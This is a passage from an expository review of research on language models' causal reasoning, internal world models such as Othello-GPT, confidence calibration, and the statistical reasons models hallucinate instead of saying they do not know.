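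Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on questions about interventions. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average. The small models lost the most on topics where people hold strong beliefs about causes, such as vaccines (21.3 points), and almost nothing on questions that already used nonsense words. These results are consistent with models relying on the text they were trained on.

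Yu and Zhou found larger drops on two other benchmarks, CRASS (274 questions) and e-CARE (1,000), where the small models lost 27.0 and 11.1 points. But those benchmarks test everyday knowledge, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with placeholders such as X1. Nobody can say what happens when an X1 falls on an X2 without knowing what X1 is.

The models in these tests also had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5's performance barely dropped on nonsense words when it could reason first, so the drop may apply mainly to immediate answers.

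*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) instead uses pairs of questions about the same three events with opposite answers. For example, the answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is no, while the answer to "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will be wrong.

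They tested a single small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures:

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually dropped from the training loss | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone hardly helped, though it didn't push the model below 50%, as pure copying would have done. Wang and colleagues credit the reasoning steps with grounding the model's answers in causal structure. A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that the training data partly revealed the answer to the test question. The reasoning steps state how the events are related, for example that no causal path leads from the first to the second, and the test question is about the same events.

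### From correlations to causes

Corr2Cause removes both the familiar words and the numbers. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built it from every causal graph of two to six variables. A small item in the same form would be:

> A, B and C are the only variables. A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C?

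Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too, so the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C, and "A causes C" is correct. Often several graphs fit. If A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known, the arrows may run A→B→C, C→B→A, or from B to both. "A causes B" then counts as wrong, because it holds in only one of the three graphs.

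About 85% of the 1,162 test questions have the answer no, so a model that always says no would look good on accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right (precision) with the share of true cases that the model finds (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, for an F1 score of 29.1. Always answering no would score 0, and guessing at random would score about 20. Models trained on the benchmark did much better until Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses or renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y.

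Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. They didn't train the models on the task, but they explained a standard procedure for working out causal graphs in the prompts. In a second version, the model first wrote the graph in a fixed format, then used it to answer.

| Model | Original questions | Variables renamed | Hypotheses reworded |
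|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | | |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on the benchmark (2023) | 94.7 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 73.0 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, writing down the graph | 86.4 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 85.4 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini, writing down the graph | 88.6 | | |

Renaming the variables made almost no difference to Qwen's performance, although it had ruined that of the trained model of 2023. This counts against Pearl's remaining objection, that a language model has to start again when a familiar causal structure appears under new names.

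One question with five variables was whether A and C have a common effect. They do, but Qwen wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly ruled out a link between A and D, and answered no. When it had to write down the graph first, it found that D was the common effect. Sun and colleagues also hid the premises and replaced the graph with one that implied the opposite answer. Qwen switched its answer in 90% of cases, so it was using the graph.

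### Judging from data and running interventions

Correlations alone cannot distinguish the chain A→B→C from the fork A←B→C, but an experiment that changes A can, because C then changes in the chain but not in the fork.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes several candidate causal graphs. An outside program picks the question on which the graphs' predictions differ most, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and raises the probability of the graphs that match the answer. If answers are right 80% of the time and two graphs with opposite predictions start out equally likely, one answer moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of the graph it matches, and a second matching answer moves them to 16 to 1.

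They report that the system, without any training, matched models trained on Corr2Cause. On an extended version with 18,000 questions and 7 to 24 variables, it beat trained models by an average of 24%. They also offer a proof that training alone can't teach a model to tell nearly identical cases apart.

These results are weak evidence about the value of experiments. The language model that read the correlations also supplies the replies about what would change, so no experiment takes place and the replies can't add information that the text lacks. The correct answer to every question in the extended version is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%. The proof assumes a simplified kind of training in which a model's internal features barely change, and Sun and colleagues' scores show that models can do well with the data alone. Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, which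 ran their own experiments, are still better evidence that a model can learn from interventions.

Programs that simulate causal systems can also supply training data. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write such programs with meaningless variable names, then trained models on questions that could be answered by running the programs. The trained models also improved on medical questions and on benchmarks built by other groups, which wouldn't normally happen if they had learned only the patterns of one question generator.

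### A board inside a model that reads only moves

A language model can reach right answers without an internal world model, so other researchers have looked for the world model directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

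Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from 20 million random games, with one token for each square a player can choose. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because when they picked one of the four possible openings and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

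A list of Othello moves shows which squares are occupied but not each disc's current colour, which may have changed many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square's state from the model's activations. The best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% of squares when applied to an untrained copy of the model, so the probes weren't computing the board state by themselves.

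Simple linear probes failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they failed because the model encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work with those labels, and adding or subtracting a direction changes the moves the model predicts, as with the truth directions described earlier.

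The best evidence comes from editing the model's representation of the board. Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the model finish its computation. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so the model must have been calculating legal moves from its representation of the board.

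### A street map that doesn't fit together

A model can predict legal moves in a game without keeping track of the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, though it keeps no record of the board.

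They proposed two stricter tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states. It looks for the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not the other, and measures how many of these the model gets right; the random Connect 4 program gets none of them right.

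Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. The models did poorly, even though nearly 100% of their turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and probes could apparently read the taxi's current location from their activations. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the predicted routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

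The map may exaggerate the problem, since even rare errors add false streets when a model produces enough routes. But the models' route planning also broke down when Vafa and colleagues forced them to take detours, which a driver with a decent map could handle.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, but a version trained on about 130,000 championship games, a smaller and much less varied set, did not.

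### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model built like a language model and trained on simulated orbits learns only to predict the orbits, as Kepler could, or also learns the law that explains them, as Newton did. The model predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't encountered.

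To find out what it had learned, they trained it a little further on small new tasks and studied how it generalised. For a world with a limited number of states, such as a board game, they give every state a random label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few examples and compare its predictions for other inputs. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state after input $x$, and $\hat{m}(x)$ is the model's prediction, the two measures are

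$$\text{respecting state} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

A model that predicts 1 for every input scores perfectly on the first measure and 0 on the second. A model that learns in terms of the true states does well on both.

The states of an orbit are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the test, and the model did poorly on it. They also trained the model to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. The forces were badly wrong, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one set of solar systems to another. In principle, the right accelerations could be calculated from the positions the model predicted, since three successive positions are enough, but the model didn't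 use them for the new task.

In new tasks, the Othello models tended to mistakenly treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even if the discs were in different places.

### Causal models and local rules

The board edits are the clearest evidence of a causal model in this work, because changing one square correctly changed the moves the model predicted as legal, even on boards that legal play could not produce. Othello-GPT has a model of one small world, which it uses for the task it was trained on. By contrast, the detours and the force predictions are the clearest evidence that other models learned rules that work on familiar routes and orbits but fail as soon as the task changes.

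Someone persuaded by the Othello-GPT result can attribute the other failures to training. In random games, any mistake about the board eventually produces an illegal move, which raises the loss. On ordinary taxi routes, a false belief about a street that few taxis use seldom raises the loss, and a model can predict an orbit perfectly well by fitting an ellipse, without representing gravity. To explain why forces fail to emerge, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's design and training that favour some solutions over others. If that is right, the orbit result shows a limit of one way of training a model, not of prediction in general.

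Vafa and colleagues can reply that the board edits test only the original task. Predicting legal moves requires a board, so a model that uses one for that task may not rely on it for others, and their new tasks suggest that it often won't. Both accounts can be true, because the same model can calculate the board, use it to choose a move, and still learn a new task from the list of legal moves.

Tests of large language models also gave mixed results. Qwen's answers followed a swapped causal graph, much as Othello-GPT's moves followed an edited board. GPT-5.2's collapse over the word "hard" looks more like the taxi model's failure on detours. Large models can also apply causal laws they have read, such as Newton's, whereas the orbit model had only positions to learn from.

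## Token probabilities and calibration

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the last part of the common claim, that a model has no idea how sure it is, looks wrong. But these are probabilities of wordings, and a user wants to know how likely a claim is to be true.

### One claim in many wordings

Suppose a model that has to name the capital of Australia gives its possible answers these (made-up) probabilities:

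| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.28 |
| Canberra | 0.25 |
| It's Canberra | 0.22 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0.05 |

The most likely single answer is wrong, even though the right city has 0.67 of the probability across all its wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, giving the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even though they mean the same thing. But *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that when a model chooses from a list, other wordings can't change its choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the list here is "Sydney" and "Canberra", other wordings could change the choice, because they have 0.47 of the probability and the gap is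 0.03.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret for long answers. If a model writes 200 tokens and gives each one a probability of 0.9, the product is about 7 in ten billion, even if every sentence is true. The product is so small mostly because the answer could have been written in many other ways. Averaging the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but then the word that matters has little effect on the result. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", if the first five words each have a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" has 0.20, the average is still 0.85.

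Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems if the model sees the options and answers with a letter, because the whole answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered this format crucial, and many of the results below come from it. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and had another model group them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

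### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

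$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

If a model gives ten answers a confidence of 90% each and seven are right, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25. At 70% confidence, the score is (0.63 + 1.47)/10 = 0.21. When all the answers share one confidence $p$ and a fraction $r$ of them are right, the score equals $r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$. Here the first term is 0.21 at any confidence. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.04 at 90% confidence and zero at 70%.

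| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the right ones, 92% for the wrong ones | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% for the right ones, 10% for the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second row has the best ECE, but it doesn't help a user find the three wrong answers. The third row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, despite having the worst ECE. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports the Brier score alongside ECE because ECE "completely fails to capture" how well confidence separates the two. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, but a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is poor.

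### Why lowering the loss favours calibration

Nothing in the pretraining loss mentions calibration, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument that a low loss requires some of it. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose that these add up to $\hat{p}(A) = 0.9$, but only a fraction $p(A) = 0.7$ of real texts belong to the set. Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

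$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - \hat{p}(A) + s\,\hat{p}(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$, here 0.2. The slope is positive, so making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. The best value is about 0.26, which brings the total for $A$ down to 0.7 and the loss down by 0.15. Only when the two totals match does this kind of rescaling stop helping. Training moves the parameters wherever the loss falls, so a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment should end up with a small gap. (Kalai and colleagues need this for a proof that base models must make some errors.)

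The result is limited because it covers only one threshold and requires only that totals match. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day also gets the total number of rainy days right. The result also concerns calibration to what people write, which may be false. If a fifth of the texts on a subject repeat a myth, a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated to the text.

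Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to the meanings of answers. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its most likely answer, such as "Paris" in any wording, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. It could lower its loss by shifting probability away from all wordings of that answer. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help, and conjecture that training finds these adjustments. To make one, the model must estimate how likely its answer is to mean "Paris" before it produces the first word, so they expected calibration where that estimate is easy to learn.

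More than 650 tests covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, even though these got many more questions wrong.

### Early evidence from GPT-4 and Anthropic's models

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often each answer was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

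Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had already found that base models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size but suffered when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The researchers then asked each model to judge whether its own answer to a question was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "(A)", called P(True), as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped on short answers.

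In a further experiment, they trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled answers. The table shows the results for the largest model, trained either on trivia questions alone or on all four tasks listed.

| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | All four: AUROC | All four: Brier |
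|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were far off until its training included arithmetic. On unfamiliar tasks they were mostly too low. The model's predictions relied at least partly on self-knowledge, since Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. How much they relied on it is unclear, because a model could also learn which questions are hard for everyone.

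They also tested a version of their model trained with human feedback. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, but changing one number, the temperature, largely fixed them on three sets of questions. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves the most likely answer the same. With their temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%.

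### What post-training does to the probabilities

A simple case shows why training on rewards would cause overconfidence. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, "Canberra" has a 70% chance of being right and "Sydney" has a 30% chance. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers "Canberra". The pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. A model trained this way should become certain of its best guess, even when the evidence for it is weak.

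Newer models show the expected loss of calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test. They ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat format that marks who is speaking.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no chat format | ECE, post-trained in chat |
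|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration appears even without the chat format, so it comes from the training itself, but the format adds to it. P(True) also became worse calibrated, with an ECE for Gemma 3 27B of 0.043 in the base version and 0.318 in the chat version. This is partly because models favour their own answers. Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, with nothing else changed, lowered P(True) by 16 percentage points on average and its ECE by about 0.10.

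The evidence is less consistent about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models related to Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on human preferences. This fits the argument about rewards, because imitation uses the same loss as pretraining. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that further training on examples restored calibration in a Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. But *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 2, whose developers published the model from each stage, and found that its ECE on trivia was already 0.163 after imitation alone, then rose to 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning.

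These results are compatible if imitation produces calibration only on questions like those in the examples. The examples in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as its tests. A general collection of confident, correct answers could instead teach a model to sound certain about things it doesn't know.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the damage persists because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration.

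### Confidence after long reasoning

Token probability also stops being a good measure of confidence when a model reasons at length before answering. Once the reasoning has reached "so the total is 12", the model will give "12" a probability near 1 in the final answer, because it is copying a result. Any doubt was in the earlier steps. The probability of the answer itself would be the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to 12, which can't be calculated from a single response.

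Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to break calibration for a related reason, which is that a model can't predict an answer it still has to work out. Base models that were calibrated on school mathematics when they answered at once became miscalibrated when they reasoned first, and surprisingly they were underconfident. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy justified. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on competition problems.

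### Repairing the probabilities

If developers have labelled questions, they can easily improve calibration by choosing the temperature, or a more flexible correction, that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers. *BAS* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind typically cut ECE from 60–90% to low single digits on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. But a low ECE alone is a modest achievement, because assigning the model's average accuracy to every question would also produce one. The corrections also transfer poorly to other kinds of questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of questions and used it on others, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on the original kind.

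*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates an assistant without labelled answers. It chooses the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to those of a base model, using only questions on which both pick the same option. Questions on which they disagree are left out because the base model's confidence is then about a different answer. If the base model gives the assistant's choice less than 25% on a four-option question, matching it can push the temperature up without limit, which moves the probability of every option towards 25%. With a base model from Google as the reference, the method cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

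*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recovers some information from the disagreements by weighting them. If the base model gives 40% to its own choice and 30% to the assistant's, the ratio is 0.75. If the same ratio averages 0.8 in other base models, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a full question. Over twelve models, average ECE on the medical questions was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 using agreements only and 0.051 with the weights. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of options.

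For free-form answers, Tan and colleagues run the assistant's answer through its base model and average the base model's token probabilities. The table shows the ECE for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| P(True) | 0.248 | 0.444 | 0.553 | 0.297 |
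| The base model's token probabilities | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| The assistant's own, rescaled using labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The base model helps on all four sets, but its confidence is still off by 25 to 30 points on two of them. This is unsurprising because that confidence is an average over tokens, which still measures wording.

Tan and colleagues also developed a version that takes less computation because it doesn't run the whole base model. They trained a linear map from the assistant's last-layer activations to those of the base model and calculated the probabilities from the result. Across five sets of questions and three assistants, this method had an average ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full base model and 0.370 for the assistants' own probabilities. Post-training therefore leaves much of the information about confidence in the activations,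 even though the output probabilities no longer reflect it.

### Who can still see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities and apply these repairs. Customers of commercial models see only what the interface returns, and developers' forum posts suggest that it returns less than it used to. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error that OpenAI's interface was expected to give for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview.

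Token probabilities are still available in some cases. A developer writing in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get them with reasoning switched off, but not when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that doesn't reason, returned them in a test posted under *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that these models don't provide them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

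Turning reasoning off to see the token probabilities gives probabilities for a weaker answer. Customers using closed models also can't use base-model scoring, because it requires the assistant's own base model, which the companies don't release. These customers can still ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

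## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In November 2025, three popular assistants answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a two-part explanation of why models guess instead of admitting they don't know. Pretraining leads a model to write some falsehoods even if every training text is true. Post-training could remove most of them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises the preprint that linked a low pretraining loss to calibration.

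### Writing valid statements and recognising them

A model that wrote only valid statements would in effect have to tell them apart from errors. So we should expect a model that can't recognise errors to write some. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem.

Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose that the training texts all come from $V$. Now make up a quiz in which half the items are training texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. It marks an item "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of items it marks wrongly, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it writes an error when it generates text, then

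$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of real text that they make up. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two possible mistakes separately. If the model marks an error as valid, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the model instead marks valid texts as errors, and these make up 10% of real text, they are 5% of the quiz. A calibrated model also puts 10% of its own probability below the cutoff. Valid texts below the cutoff take up very little of that 10%,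 because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

The same bound holds for answers to a prompt, except that $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and wrong answers to that prompt. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If that birthday never appears in the training data, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error and gets half the quiz wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

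### Facts that appear once

How many errors this causes overall depends on how often a prompt concerns a fact missing from training. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often prompts concern them. If you remove one statement at random from the training data, the remaining data lacks its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. So the share of statements whose fact appears once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, is a good estimate of how often a new statement from the same source would concern a fact the model has never seen.

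For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. If 20% of birthday statements concern a birthday that appears once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthday prompts wrong. The guarantee needs a lot of data, though. With a million examples and perfect calibration, it only rules out error rates below about 8%, and with a billion, below about 19%. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

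A model can get every singleton right and still have an error rate almost exactly equal to the singleton rate. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes such a model. It is calibrated, has memorized every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random about the rest. All its errors concern people who don't appear in that data. No training method can do better while staying calibrated, because the data contains no information about those people's birthdays.

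The model in the proof has a perfect record of every fact in its training data and still produces made-up dates. This also weakens Mácha's claim that most hallucinations occur because models have no internal way to represent truth.

Adding "I don't know" to the training texts doesn't stop models from guessing. If 30% of the texts about some group of people say that the birthday is unknown, a calibrated model will say so 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%. Ordinary text also contains few such admissions, because someone who writes about a birthday usually knows it.

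### Does the singleton rate predict real errors?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, which is consistent with the $\delta$ in the formula. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts in the training data can be used to estimate how much a well-calibrated model will hallucinate.

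The simulations confirm that the mathematics describes a trained model, but they don't show how much of the hallucination in ChatGPT or Claude has this cause. Invented references, which have been among the most prominent hallucinations, probably don't. Few publications appear only once in the training data, because authors advertise their books and articles on web pages and in CVs, and other people cite them. Kalai and Vempala noted this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem without prompts or abstention.

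Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause for invented references, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The general bound covers this case, because a model that stores titles badly will also do badly on the quiz. In a similar case, they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D.

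The general bound explains more kinds of error than the singleton rate, but it is less useful for prediction because it depends on how well the model separates valid texts from errors, which nobody can determine from the training data.

The theorem about birthdays also assumes that users' prompts resemble the training data, that each fact can be written only one way, and that facts are unrelated. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the first two assumptions fail. Related facts should make guessing easier, since a person's name and country can be used to narrow down their likely birth year. Kalai and Vempala accept that the minimum error rate could be lower in the real world, which is messier.

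### Why assistants can escape the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" when asked about the person whose birthday it has never seen makes no errors about that person, which is consistent with the bound. The model puts all its probability on an answer that hardly appears in texts about birthdays, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side of the formula falls to about zero. The model is no longer a calibrated predictor of text, but an assistant doesn't need to be one.

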